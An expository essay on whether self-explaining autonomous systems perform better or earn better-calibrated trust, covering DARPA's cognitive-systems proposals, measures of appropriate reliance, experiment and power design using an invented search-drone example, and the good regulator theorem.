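# Self-explanation in autonomous systems: its effects on mission performance and on trust, and its limits as assurance of success

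## The claim that self-explaining machines perform better

An autonomous system explains itself when it produces, while operating, an account of what it did and why. Autonomous systems, such as drones, driverless ferries and software agents that run a network, choose their actions without step-by-step human direction. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, 2026) dates the wider idea of explainable artificial intelligence to 1994, when developers put an agent into a flight simulation specifically to generate explanations.

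Designers have made two claims for self-explaining systems. The first is that a machine that can explain its behaviour can also find and correct its mistakes, so its performance should improve, perhaps quickly. The second is that people should trust a machine more, or judge more accurately how much to trust it, once it gives its reasons. The claims often appear together, although a count of successful missions is relevant only to the first and a questionnaire about trust only to the second.

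### The terms, with a search drone as example

A drone searching a mountain valley for a missing hiker might leave the ridge halfway through its flight and drop to the river bed. A message telling its operator why would be a self-explanation: gusts on the ridge raised battery use above plan, and the remaining charge will cover the river bed but not both areas.

Self-reflexivity is a system's capacity to represent and reason about its own reasoning, knowledge and behaviour. The drone has some of this capacity if its software models its own route planner, including the planner's dependence on a wind forecast, and can infer that an outdated forecast makes the planner's routes unreliable. The drone could send the same message without such a model by looking it up in a table that pairs each trigger with a sentence.

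Self-assessment is a system's forecast or judgment of how well it will do, is doing or has done a task. This definition closely follows one from psychology, where Ackerman and Thompson (2017) use "metacognitive monitoring" for people's assessments of their own performance and distinguish it from "metacognitive control", which is starting, stopping or redirecting effort. If the drone estimates that it has a 70 per cent chance of covering the river bed before dusk, it has assessed itself without explaining anything.

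Mission performance is how well the system meets its assigned goals, measured by outcomes such as whether a search drone found the hiker, how soon, and how much ground it covered. Trust is a person's attitude that the system will help achieve their goals, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. The US military's research agency, DARPA (2022), informally describes trust as confidence in a system's ability to perform an "underspecified task", and ties it to assurance that the system will operate safely and as intended. Reliance is whether the person follows the system, overrides it or declines to use it. An operator may rely on a drone they distrust because no helicopter is available.

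The literature uses terms inconsistently. *Metareasoning*, a chapter for a book edited by Michael Cox and A. Raja, notes that authors use both "introspection" and "reflection" for the same concept, and "metareasoning" for both a process and an object. It also quotes the psychologist Ann Brown, who in 1987 called research into metacognition a "many-headed monster of obscure parentage".

### The promise at DARPA

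In 2002 Ronald Brachman directed the Information Processing Technology Office of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), and Zachary Lemnios was his deputy. *DARPA's New Cognitive Systems Vision* (Brachman and Lemnios, 2002) argued that fast processors and cheap memory had led engineers to build software so large that people could hardly understand, use or maintain it, and that each added part created another opening for intruders and another way for the system to fail. Brachman and Lemnios proposed a generation of "cognitive" systems, which they described as "systems that know what they're doing". These systems would be able to reason, learn, explain and reflect, and could therefore cope with circumstances nobody had foreseen.

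Brachman and Lemnios envisioned a cognitive system that would explain what it was doing and why, but would also learn from experience and advice, recover from dead ends, reflect on anomalies to anticipate the next ones, and reconfigure itself when its environment changed. They did not separately estimate how much explanation would contribute. They came closest in a staged research agenda that ran from software that helps debug itself, through networks that manage their own resources, to autonomous agents that explain their reasoning in dialogue with human partners. They wrote that these dialogues would allow the agents to increase their functionality and performance over time, so even this improvement depends on a human partner.

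They had issued a call for proposals, so they needed to explain why the work should succeed now. They cited better hardware, a decade of brain research, and working applications of artificial intelligence in deep-space missions, speech understanding and data mining. They conceded that no single factor was decisive and that the risk was significant. These arguments bear on whether anyone could build a cognitive system, but they included no comparison between a system that explains itself and one that does not.

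DARPA followed with a workshop in April 2004, where participants were more careful about which abilities depended on which. In *Report on DARPA Workshop on Self-Aware Computer Systems*, Amir, Anderson and Chaudhri separated three abilities. A self-monitoring system watches, evaluates and intervenes in its own internal processes. A self-explaining system can recount and justify its actions and inferences. An explicitly self-aware system must have a full model of itself, in a form that its general reasoning can use. Neither of the first two abilities requires such a model. Amir and colleagues also state that adaptiveness and robustness, the properties that made self-awareness attractive, do not necessarily require explicit self-awareness or even general reasoning. They report that many researchers nevertheless expected greater robustness to require explicit self-awareness.

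Cox, then at the same DARPA office, made the double claim most plainly when he proposed a Self-Explanation Learning Framework, or SELF. *DARPA seeks self-aware AI robot mega-tanks*, a facetious news item published by The Register in February 2009, reproduces several lines of his presentation. Cox argued that cognitive systems without a model of self remain brittle, breaking down when something unplanned happens. SELF would let any learning system "explain and repair itself". He expected self-explanation, combined with a module for meta-control, to bring "improved goal satisfaction", and he expected users to have "better calibrated trust" in a system able to explain itself.

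Cox's wording is narrower than the broad claim on trust and looser on performance. He promised better calibrated trust, meaning trust that rises and falls with what the machine can do, so an operator who comes to trust a poor system less is better calibrated. He also promised improved performance, but he gave no figure for the size of the improvement and, in the quoted lines, did not mention its speed. He credited the improvement jointly to self-explanation and to a "meta-control module", a component that steers the system's own reasoning. A controller can raise goal satisfaction without any explanation. For example, a fixed rule that sends the drone home at 30 per cent charge will save some flights.

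The quoted lines contain no experimental result. Under the plan they describe, DARPA would supply the basic agents as government-furnished equipment, and the contractors would work only on the self-explaining layer above. Testers could have experimented by running the same agent with and without that layer. Cox named armoured combat and tactical air missions as near-term uses, with pictures of a battle tank and a jet fighter.

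It is unclear whether DARPA ever funded SELF. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2010) puts the wider cognitive computing budget at an estimated $144.2 million for fiscal year 2010 and $90.1 million for 2011, though part of the drop came from moving machine reading research to another budget line. DARPA did allot $26.3 million for 2010 to a related project, the Personalized Assistant that Learns, and the year's plans included enabling such a system to model its own behaviour.

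Cox continued to work on the problem at the University of Maryland. In *Clashes in the Infosphere, General Intelligence, and Metacognition*, Perlis and Cox (2012) still made brittleness the central focus of their project. In slides for a talk on joining cognition with metacognition, Cox (2021) reported exciting results and described much of the work as preliminary. DARPA meanwhile returned to the promise about trust in two programmes. David Gunning presented the first, on explainable AI, as a way for users to know when to trust a system. The second was on competency-aware learning, and DARPA (2019) justified it on the grounds that machines' lack of information about their own competence harms trust and teamwork.

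### Three routes from explanation to success

An explanation changes the outcome of a mission only if someone or something acts on the information in it, whether the machine itself, its operator, or the engineers who built it.

In self-repair, the machine compares what it predicted with what it observed, explains the mismatch, and uses the explanation to change its plan, its stored knowledge or its goal. Suppose the drone predicted that it would use 2 per cent of its charge per kilometre on the ridge, but it used 4. If its software attributes the excess to gusts, it can raise its estimate of the energy needed to cross exposed ground and choose sheltered legs for the rest of the flight. If the cause is a failing battery cell, it should return home. The explanation determines which repair the machine makes, so a wrong explanation leads to the wrong repair. The benefit doesn't depend on anyone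 reading the explanation or trusting the machine.

One working example at the 2004 workshop was the "Meta-Cognitive Loop", built by researchers at the University of Maryland. It notes deviations from expectation, assesses the kind of anomaly, and guides a response while continuing to monitor. According to Amir and colleagues, even a minimal version significantly improved standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, which learn from rewards, when the rewards suddenly changed. This result supports self-monitoring more directly than self-explanation, because a minimal loop can react to an anomaly without explaining much about its cause. Amir and colleagues also describe KRAKEN, a program from the company Cycorp that asks people questions to fill a knowledge base. Early versions did not represent why they were asking a question, and Amir and colleagues judged that this and similar gaps substantially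 reduced the program's effectiveness. Cycorp then had KRAKEN keep a formal record of the whole interaction, which the program can reason about. The workshop report gives no measurement of the effect of this change.

The operator's route has more steps. The message about the river bed helps if the operator knows from a local forester that the river floods in the afternoon, and so sends the drone to the upper meadows instead. The message must arrive in time, the operator must read and understand it, a decision must still be open, and the new decision must be better than the one the operator would have made anyway. More messages do not guarantee better decisions, and Beyer and colleagues warn that a continuous stream of explanations may cause users to overlook important content. Trust also affects performance through the operator's decisions. Added trust helps the mission if the drone is right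 and the operator would otherwise have overruled it, but does harm if the drone is wrong.

Developers can also use explanations, usually after the flight. If twenty drones in a row report that gusts drained their batteries, the team can correct the wind model or fit a larger battery. Brachman and Lemnios had this use in mind when they put software that helps debug itself at the first stage of their agenda. One of the designs that Beyer and colleagues review would let developers trace an unexpected behaviour back to the requirement that caused it. These uses benefit later missions, not the flights being explained.

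Cox's promised benefit to goal satisfaction therefore depends on self-repair working, while the promised benefit to trust depends on a person reading the explanation and judging the machine by it. A project could deliver one without the other.

### Success without explanation, and explanation without success

Most capable systems do not explain themselves. Amir and colleagues use John McCarthy's example of a fish to show what self-awareness would add to a machine. The fish cannot review its past swimming while at rest so as to swim better next time, or take lessons from a more experienced fish, yet it swims very well. They also cite operating systems and insects as examples of self-monitoring that may involve no general reasoning. Beyer and colleagues observe that the performance of technical systems has risen sharply while the systems have become harder to understand, and that the vast majority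 cannot yet explain themselves. In medical imaging, a network may highlight the pixels that most influenced its classification, but a clinician still has to supply the causal link between the image, the highlighted region and the diagnosis.

A machine can also explain its behaviour accurately and still fail. Cao et al. (2024) describe a simulated robot that sets a table with blocks. Their method tracks whether the assumptions behind the robot's behaviour hold, estimates the probability that the robot will complete its task, and computes how that probability would differ under other assumptions. It uses these results to generate explanations, including explanations of the robot's failures. Such an explanation may be accurate and useful even though the robot has not set the table. Similarly, the drone could correctly report that it ran out of charge at ten past two because the headwind exceeded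 the forecast, without having found the hiker.

A system can have the ability to explain its tasks without the ability to perform them well, or the reverse, partly because engineers often build the two as separate components. *Explaining Task Processing in Cognitive Assistants that Learn* presents an explainer for CALO, a personal software assistant. A software wrapper extracts the relevant information from the program that executes the tasks, and an explanation component turns it into a formal justification and then into a form that users can follow. The design is meant to be re-used with other task-execution systems. Adding or removing an explainer that only reads the execution in this way doesn't change how well the assistant does its tasks, unless a person or another program acts on the explainer's output.

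### What researchers had built by 2026

The review by Beyer and colleagues at Kiel University is the fullest survey of existing work, and they describe it as the first systematic one. It grew out of a project on a self-explaining autonomous ferry. They define self-explainability as the ability "to generate and output explanations of behaviour at runtime". An explanation must contain the important features of the situation, at least one reason, and the steps of the behaviour. For example, "I left the ridge for the river bed because gusts had drained the battery" would qualify, but "Because of the gusts" would not. They use "runtime" broadly, to include accounts given during the action, shortly after it, or in a later forensic analysis. The explaining component can also be external if it works as part of the extended system.

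Beyer and colleagues searched four digital libraries in April 2025 and found 507 publications. Screening left 105, of which only 56 defined explainability, even implicitly, and 24 met the definition of self-explainability. They acknowledge that they were somewhat flexible in including even these 24, because many were concepts or proofs of concept that left the decisive development to future work. They then placed the 24 on a scale from 0 to 5, modelled on the levels of autonomy used for vehicles. Each level includes the abilities of the levels below it.

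| Level | What the system does | Non-conceptual approaches among the 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Provides no explanation | 0 |
| 1 | Holds an explanation that someone can access at runtime | 8 |
| 2 | Recognises behaviour that needs explaining and explains it unprompted | 5 |
| 3 | Tailors explanations to different audiences | 0 |
| 4 | Adapts explanations to needs, or elaborates on request | 0 |
| 5 | Explains all past, present, future and hypothetical behaviour to every relevant audience | 0 |

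The other eleven papers are conceptual, and they contain the only designs that reach level 3 or 4. The review's text places a framework named MAB-EX (monitor, analyse, build, explain) at level 4 as a concept, but its table gives that level to a different design. The scale defines level 1 as only readiness for self-explanation, which leaves five realised approaches that explain themselves in the full sense. They concern a smart home, a model car, an aircraft assembly line, a driving simulator and the detection of camouflaged objects. The search terms centred on words such as "self-explaining" and "self-diagnosing", so the review may have missed systems that do the same under another name. Still, five is a small base for general claims about what self-explaining machines achieve.

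Beyer and colleagues found no formal or de facto standard for evaluating self-explanations. Researchers chose whatever measure seemed sensible for their own case, such as readability, coherence, similarity to a baseline, or fidelity to the underlying model. Many preferred scores that a computer can calculate, because studies with people are slow and expensive. No work on self-explanation had yet tested robustness, meaning how stable an explanation remains under small changes. The measure closest to mission performance is "effectiveness", for which participants typically do a task once with explanations and once without. Some researchers then time the task or count the clicks. Others ask participants whether the explanations helped, and also report the answers as effectiveness.

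## How to tell a gain in performance from a gain in trust

Suppose a study finds that operators who read a drone's explanations complete more missions and report more trust in the drone than operators who do not. The explanations may have helped them recognise bad plans, which requires information about those plans. Alternatively, they may have approved more plans, good and bad, and completed more missions because most of the plans were good. A confident tone in the explanations may be enough to win those extra approvals.

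### The arithmetic of a supervised mission

Consider a mission in which the drone proposes a plan and the operator either follows it or overrides it with a plan of their own. A plan is right if it would complete the mission. Four rates then determine the share of missions that succeed, S:

S = a[c + (1 − c)h] + (1 − a)(1 − w)h

Here a is how often the drone's plan is right, c is how often the operator follows a right plan, w is how often the operator follows a wrong plan, and h is how often the operator's own plan succeeds after an override. If the drone's plan is right, the mission succeeds when the operator follows it, or overrides it and succeeds with their own plan. If the drone's plan is wrong, the mission succeeds only when the operator overrides it and their own plan succeeds.

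The table compares three operators whose own plans succeed 60 per cent of the time (h = 0.6). One column assumes the drone is right on 80 per cent of missions, and the other assumes it is right on 50 per cent.

| Operator | c | w | S if a = 0.8 | S if a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows 70 per cent of plans, right or wrong | 0.7 | 0.7 | 74.0% | 53.0% |
| Follows 90 per cent of plans, right or wrong | 0.9 | 0.9 | 78.0% | 51.0% |
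| Follows 90 per cent of right plans and half the wrong ones | 0.9 | 0.5 | 82.8% | 63.0% |

With the better drone, going from 70 to 90 per cent compliance gains 4 points, although the operator knows nothing more about any plan. With the worse drone, the same change costs 2 points. Multiplying out the formula shows why:

S = h + ac(1 − h) − (1 − a)wh

Following a right plan gains the missions that the operator would have failed alone, and following a wrong plan loses the missions that the operator would have saved. An operator without discernment follows right and wrong plans equally often, so c and w are the same number, r, and the formula shrinks to:

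S = h + r(a − h)

Undiscerning trust therefore helps only when the drone is right more often than the operator (a > h). It does harm when a < h and makes no difference when the two are equal.

Two of the experiments re-analysed in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) fit this rule. Lai and Tan asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with help from an AI that consistently outperformed them. People performed better in the conditions in which they accepted more of the AI's predictions. Bansal and colleagues instead chose an AI about as accurate as their participants, who answered questions from a law school admission test. Explanations raised scores when the AI was right and lowered them when it was wrong, and the researchers detected no overall improvement.

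The short formula also means that an undiscerning operator's success rate lies between h and a. In the example, the operator who follows 90 per cent of plans succeeds on 78 per cent of missions, less than the drone would unsupervised. The discerning operator succeeds on 82.8 per cent, more than either the drone or the operator would alone. A team that outperforms both of its members must be using some discernment, although the operator may have had it before anyone added explanations.

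Success can rise even when operators' judgment gets worse. With the better drone, each extra point of c raises success by 0.32 points, while each extra point of w lowers it by only 0.12. If a persuasive explanation raised c from 0.7 to 0.8 and w from 0.7 to 0.9, operators would accept wrong plans more readily than right ones, yet success would rise slightly, from 74 to 74.8 per cent. Success may also have risen because the drone itself improved. If operators keep following 70 per cent of plans but the drone is right 85.7 per cent of the time, success is again 78 per cent. A performance gain alone therefore does not show that operators learned anything from the explanation.

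The formula assumes that h is the same whether the drone is right or wrong. But fog may cause both the drone and the operator to fail, so overrides may succeed least often when the drone is wrong. The rule about undiscerning trust still holds if h stands for the operator's average success across all missions, but spotting a wrong plan helps less.

In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) analyse yes-or-no decisions, such as granting or refusing a loan, where overriding a recommendation corrects it if it was wrong and causes an error if it was right. In a hypothetical example, people follow half the recommendations of an AI that is 70 per cent accurate, and half their decisions are correct. One type of explanation reduces the share of recommendations they follow to 30 per cent and another raises it to 90 per cent, but both raise the accuracy of their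 decisions to 60 per cent. People follow only correct recommendations with the first type, and every override is a mistake with the second. Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that studies should report accuracy and reliance together.

### Measures of appropriate reliance

Trust enters the formula only through c and w. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance when time pressure, perceived risk or self-confidence also affect the decision. Gunning's 2017 slides for DARPA's explainable AI programme list task performance and trust as separate measures of an explanation, alongside user satisfaction, the user's understanding of the system, and the ability to find and correct the system's errors.

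Sanneman and Shah (2020) share Cox's aim of calibrated trust. In *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots*, they recommend pairing a trust questionnaire with a behavioural measure such as compliance, which is how often a person's decisions match the robot's. Compliance doesn't show whether reliance is appropriate, because it rises whether people follow more right plans or more wrong ones. Researchers need to count the right plans followed (c) and the wrong plans followed (w) separately.

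*Adjust for Trust* (2025) measures over-reliance and under-reliance in cases where the user's initial decision differed from the AI's. Over-reliance is the share of wrong recommendations that the user switches to, and under-reliance is the share of right recommendations that the user does not switch to. Within these cases, they correspond to w and 1 − c, respectively.

Schemmer and colleagues introduced a stricter pair of measures in 2023. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the four outcomes behind them:

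| User's first decision | AI's advice | User switches to the advice | User keeps the first decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Correct AI reliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance |

Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in the upper row where the user switches, and relative self-reliance is the share in the lower row where the user does not. Both equal 1 for a perfect user. Neither measure counts cases where the user and the AI agreed from the start, so that agreement is not credited to the explanation.

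These measures require a first decision made without the AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively and found that 20 collected such a decision. Schoeffer and colleagues object that people in many real settings do not decide independently before they see the AI's advice, and that those who do may cling to their first answer. A drone operator who had to plan each search before seeing the drone's plan would also lose flying time. Researchers can avoid asking for a first decision by estimating c and w from final decisions, if they know which plans were right.

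Researchers have not settled on common measures of reliance. According to Raees and Papangelis, ten of the studies used relative AI reliance and nine used relative self-reliance. Eight counted how often people agreed with the AI, and eight how often they switched answers, but neither count distinguishes right advice from wrong.

The word "over-reliance" also has several meanings. Schoeffer and colleagues apply it to a person who follows a larger share of recommendations than the AI gets right. An operator who follows 70 per cent of the plans from a drone that is right 80 per cent of the time therefore under-relies on it. *Adjust for Trust* defines over-reliance as the share of wrong recommendations a person follows, so the same operator would score 70 per cent if they followed 70 per cent of the drone's wrong plans.

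Guo and colleagues measure the harm from misplaced reliance on the AI as lost performance instead of counting errors. They compare people with an ideal decision-maker who uses the available information as well as possible to choose between the human's answer and the AI's. People can lose performance by following the AI too often or too rarely (reliance loss) and by following it on the wrong occasions (discrimination loss).

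A simplified version of the drone example illustrates these losses. An operator who could always tell right plans from wrong ones would follow the 80 per cent that are right and succeed on 60 per cent of the rest, a total success rate of 92 per cent. If that operator could follow only 70 per cent of plans, the rate would be 88 per cent. The real operator, who follows 70 per cent of plans without telling right from wrong, succeeds 74 per cent of the time. The reliance loss is therefore 4 points and the discrimination loss is 14.

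Guo and colleagues found that people in Bansal's experiment followed the AI somewhat too often, but that this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the lost performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions. This suggests that an explanation should help people tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones, and that adjusting their overall trust would achieve little.

However, discrimination loss can shrink even if people get no better at telling good plans from bad. When the undiscerning drone operator goes from following 70 per cent of plans to 90 per cent, the loss falls from 14 points to 8, and it would reach zero if the operator followed every plan. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes the underlying limit. The more often people follow an AI, the narrower the range of accuracy they can achieve,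 and if they always follow it, their accuracy equals the AI's. Comparisons of discernment are therefore safest between groups that follow the system about equally often.

Researchers can also estimate how much an explanation could help before they recruit participants. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines the value of information as the improvement in an ideal decision-maker's expected performance from seeing a signal. An ideal drone operator with no information about individual plans would follow all of them and succeed on 80 per cent of missions. Knowing exactly which plans are wrong would raise this to 92 per cent, so the value of an explanation to this operator is at most 12 percentage points. An explanation that only restates data already on the screen has no value to an ideal operator, though it may help a real one who is short of time.

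### An experiment that separates the effects

An explanation can affect a mission through the drone's own repairs or through the operator, and an experiment can switch each path on or off. In a factorial design, researchers vary whether the explanation module feeds the drone's controller and whether the operator sees the module's output, with one arm for each of the four combinations. Two additional control arms help to show why operators respond to what they see. The values in the table are invented to show the pattern of results, with h = 0.6 throughout.

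| Arm | Feeds controller | Operator sees, besides the plan | a | c | w | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | Nothing | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 74.0% |
| Controller only | Yes | Nothing | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 81.0% |
| Operator only | No | Explanation | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 82.8% |
| Both | Yes | Explanation | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 89.4% |
| Placebo | No | Placebo explanation | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 78.0% |
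| Track record | No | The drone's past success rate | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 80.0% |

The difference between "controller only" and "neither" isolates the effect of self-repair, because nobody reads the explanations in either arm. Operators may still notice that the drone flies better and follow it more often, in which case the difference would include some effect of trust. To check for this, researchers can measure a directly by running every proposed plan to its end in simulation, whatever the operator decided.

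Showing the explanation to the operator adds 8.8 points over "neither" in this example, but that comparison cannot show how much of the gain comes from the explanation's content. A placebo explanation looks like an explanation but carries no information about the decision, for example "The planner selected this route because it received the highest score." It should match the real explanations in length, timing and tone. The 4.8-point gap between "operator only" and "placebo" then measures the effect of the information, and the 4-point gap between "placebo" and "neither" measures the effect of receiving a message of that form.

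Operators in the track-record arm read one fixed line, such as "This drone's plans have succeeded on 80 per cent of comparable missions." If they know that their own plans succeed only 60 per cent of the time, they do best to follow every drone plan, which raises their success rate to 80 per cent. If operators who read explanations do no better than those who read this line, the explanations have given them little useful information about each plan.

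Lai and Tan's experiment had versions of both controls. People who saw the AI's prediction with a random heatmap, whose highlighting was unrelated to the prediction, did better than people who saw the prediction alone. People who saw the prediction with a statement of the AI's accuracy did best of all, ahead of those who saw the genuine heatmap. Guo and colleagues suggest that the accuracy statement helped people distinguish the cases where the AI's predictions were more reliable than their own judgment, but this is conjecture, since the same statement accompanied every review. Guo and colleagues also consider the experiment poorly suited to studying whether people and AI together can outperform either alone, because the AI was so much better than the people.

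The "both" arm tests whether the two uses interfere with each other. Self-repair alone adds 7 points and the operator's reading alone adds 8.8, so adding the two gains would give 89.8 per cent. The formula gives 89.4, because a better drone leaves fewer errors for the operator to catch. Engineers should leave the software unchanged during the trial, because any fixes they made after reading the explanations would add a further effect to the arms that received them.

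Researchers can estimate w only from missions in which the drone is wrong, and a good drone is rarely wrong. An operator who supervises 20 missions with a drone that is right 80 per cent of the time will see about four wrong plans. Researchers can therefore introduce errors deliberately, for instance by giving the drone an outdated wind forecast on the same selected missions in every arm. The module should explain the resulting plan itself, because an explanation written by the researchers might expose the error more clearly than the module's would.

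Seeding errors changes a, which can reverse the result. If researchers make half the plans wrong, undiscerning trust lowers success from 53 to 51 per cent, although it would have raised success in the field. It is better to measure c and w in the experiment and calculate S with the error rate expected in real use. This assumes that operators would behave the same way with fewer errors, so seeded errors should be rare enough that operators don't start to expect them.

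### Why mediation analysis is weak evidence

Many studies compare only two groups, one with explanations and one without. To find out whether trust produced a performance gain, researchers may use mediation analysis. They estimate how much the explanation raises trust and how strongly trust predicts performance within each group, then multiply the two numbers to get the part of the gain that passed through trust.

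Random assignment makes the comparison between the groups fair, but participants' levels of trust were not randomly assigned. Within a group, operators who trust the drone more may also be more experienced or have drawn easier missions. If operators answer the questionnaire after the flights, success may have produced the trust. Any of these would make trust look like a cause of performance.

The drone example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the real explanation and the placebo raise trust scores equally, but the explanation raises success by 8.8 points and the placebo by only 4. An analyst might credit all 8.8 points to trust if the operators who understood the messages best also reported the most trust. But 4.8 of those points come from the information in the explanation, and raising trust by other means would not produce them.

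Researchers can strengthen the analysis by measuring trust before the mission's outcome is known and by calculating how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to explain the result. A more direct remedy is to change trust experimentally. The placebo and track-record arms do this only approximately, because a placebo message also takes time to read and may distract the operator.

### Testing whether improvement is rapid

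A single score cannot test a claim that a system improves rapidly, because the claim is about a rate. Suppose two drones both complete 60 per cent of missions at first and would eventually complete 85 per cent. The first closes about 63 per cent of the remaining gap every 20 missions, and the second takes 50 missions to do the same. The first reaches 80 per cent after about 32 missions and the second after about 80. By mission 200 they complete 85.0 and 84.5 per cent, so a test at that point would miss almost all of the difference in how fast they improved.

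An early test has the opposite problem. At mission 20 the drones score about 76 and 68 per cent, but a drone that started at 76 per cent and never learned would get the same score as the faster learner. Researchers therefore need the whole learning curve, which plots success against the number of missions flown, with and without the explanation module. They can then report how many missions each version needs to reach a success rate chosen in advance, such as 80 per cent.

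A drone can meet the criterion by luck. If the criterion is 16 successes in the last 20 missions, a drone with a true success rate of 75 per cent will meet it in about 41 per cent of 20-mission blocks. Researchers should therefore repeat the whole learning process many times, or fit a curve to all the results. They should also keep the runs that never reach the criterion, because dropping them would make a module that sometimes fails look fast.

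During supervised missions, operators also get better at planning, and their trust changes as they see the drone succeed and fail. To isolate the drone's improvement, researchers can pause its learning at intervals and test it without an operator on new missions. There is little evidence on how people's reliance develops. Raees and Papangelis note that most studies use fixed measures for each interaction and do little to explore changes over time.

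### How many missions a study needs

Mission success is a noisy measure, because each mission yields only a success or a failure, and weather or luck may decide which. The usual targets for a study are 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect if it exists, and a two-sided significance level of 5 per cent. For two success rates p and q, the number of independent missions needed in each arm is approximately:

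n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

For a questionnaire score, each arm needs about 15.7/d² people, where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The table applies these formulas to the drone example and to a trust score that rises by half a standard deviation.

| Comparison | Needed in each arm |
|---|---|
| 74% against 78% success (undiscerning trust) | About 1,780 missions |
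| 74% against 82.8% success (discernment) | About 340 missions |
| 78% against 82.8% success (placebo against explanation) | About 1,070 missions |
| Half a standard deviation on a trust score | About 63 people |

Small studies therefore detect effects on trust more easily than effects on performance. With 63 people in each arm flying one mission each, a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change in trust, but only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting the performance gain from discernment and about an 8 per cent chance of detecting the performance gain from undiscerning trust. If a study finds that explanations raised trust but had no significant effect on performance, it may simply have been too small to detect that effect.

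The contrast depends on the sizes of the effects. A rise from 74 to 78 per cent is about 0.09 standard deviations of a single mission's outcome, and a rise to 82.8 per cent is about 0.2. Detecting an equally small shift in trust would take an equally large study. The effect on trust of half a standard deviation is an assumption, although a questionnaire about the drone, given just after people have read its messages, may well show a larger effect than the missions do.

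Having each person fly many missions reduces the number of people needed, but missions flown by the same person are not independent. If 5 per cent of the variation in outcomes comes from differences between operators and each operator flies 20 missions, the required number of missions nearly doubles. Comparing 74 with 82.8 per cent then requires about 33 operators per arm, fewer than the trust score requires. Comparing 74 with 78 per cent requires about 174 per arm. The experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had 309 participants on average, which would give about 52 people per arm in the six-arm drone experiment.

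Researchers need far fewer missions if they measure how operators respond to wrong plans. In the example, operators follow 90 per cent of wrong plans with the placebo and 50 per cent with the real explanation. By the same formula, researchers need about 17 wrong plans in each arm to detect that difference. If the drone is wrong a fifth of the time, that takes about 85 missions in each arm, compared with 1,070 to detect the difference's effect on success. The formula is rough for such small numbers, so a careful study would plan for more. Researchers would still have to measure a, c and h to work out how the difference affects the number of completed missions.

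## What a system can and cannot establish about its own success

Researchers can measure success by counting completed missions, but a drone that approves its own plan before take-off has to predict success with the sensors and software it carries. According to one body of theory, good control requires a model, which seems to favour machines that model themselves. According to another, no system can know itself completely. Both contain sound mathematics, but designers can easily infer too much from either.

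### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove that anyone who builds a successful controller must also build a model. Engineers already modelled air traffic and hormone balances in sheep, but only because a model might help. Conant and Ashby wanted to move model-making "from optional to compulsory".

In their set-up, events occur in the system with fixed probabilities, the regulator responds to each event with an action, and the event and action together determine an outcome. The regulator may choose among several actions at random. Conant and Ashby call it optimal if it makes the outcomes as predictable as possible, which means that it minimises their entropy:

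H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy is zero if the same outcome always occurs and grows as probability spreads over more outcomes.

The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator always responds to the same event with the same action. Suppose a drone meeting a certain gust sometimes banks left and sometimes right, with different outcomes. Shifting some probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one would lower the entropy of the outcomes, so the drone's rule was not optimal. Under an optimal rule, all the actions the drone might take in that gust lead to the same outcome, so a designer can keep one and delete the others without changing the outcome. This leaves a mapping from events to actions, which Conant and Ashby call a model of the system. They acknowledge that some optimal regulators vary their actions unnecessarily and so are not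 models in this sense. They also assume that the system's statistics stay roughly constant. If the statistics drift slowly, the mapping has to change with them.

The theorem uses "model" in a weak sense. A three-row table that assigns a rotor setting to wind from the left, wind from the right and still air could satisfy it. The commentary *good regulator theorem* (2021) points out that reinforcement learning researchers would call such a mapping a policy, and that the theorem has no bearing on what they call world models. John Wentworth's essay *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* adds that a regulator that copies its input to its output would qualify, and that the proof assumes the regulator knows the system's state perfectly. Low entropy also does not imply success, since a drone that never leaves its hangar has a perfectly predictable outcome but finds no hikers.

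Wentworth then works out when a controller needs an internal model. Suppose the drone surveys the valley first and learns its task afterwards, by radio: find the hiker, guide a rescue party, or pick a landing site. It must make the best possible decision whichever task arrives, while storing as little information as it can. If any two different conclusions about the valley would call for different decisions in at least one of the possible tasks, the drone has to store exactly what its survey implies, meaning the probability of each state the valley might be in. A drone with one fixed task might need to store much less.

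### From a model of the valley to a model of the drone

These results concern a model of the thing controlled, which for the drone means wind, terrain and perhaps its own airframe, but not its control software. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that whenever an agent can keep itself and its surroundings within a set of acceptable states, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs that it updates from its sensors. The theorem does not show that a system needs a self-model to regulate itself, because these beliefs are about the environment even if the agent is regulating only its own internal state, as an animal regulates its body temperature.

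The model may also be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which works without any changing internal state. Their theorem applies to the doorstop, but the belief an observer attributes to it never changes. A detective who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects is at the other extreme, because the attributed beliefs change to reflect what the detective has found out. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always start by building a model.

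A designer could get closer to a self-model by adding a second controller that monitors and adjusts the drone's planner. For instance, it could halve the planned range if the wind forecast is more than three hours old. Conant and Ashby's theorem would then apply to the second controller, but that one rule might be enough to satisfy the theorem. The second controller would have no model of itself and would not produce explanations.

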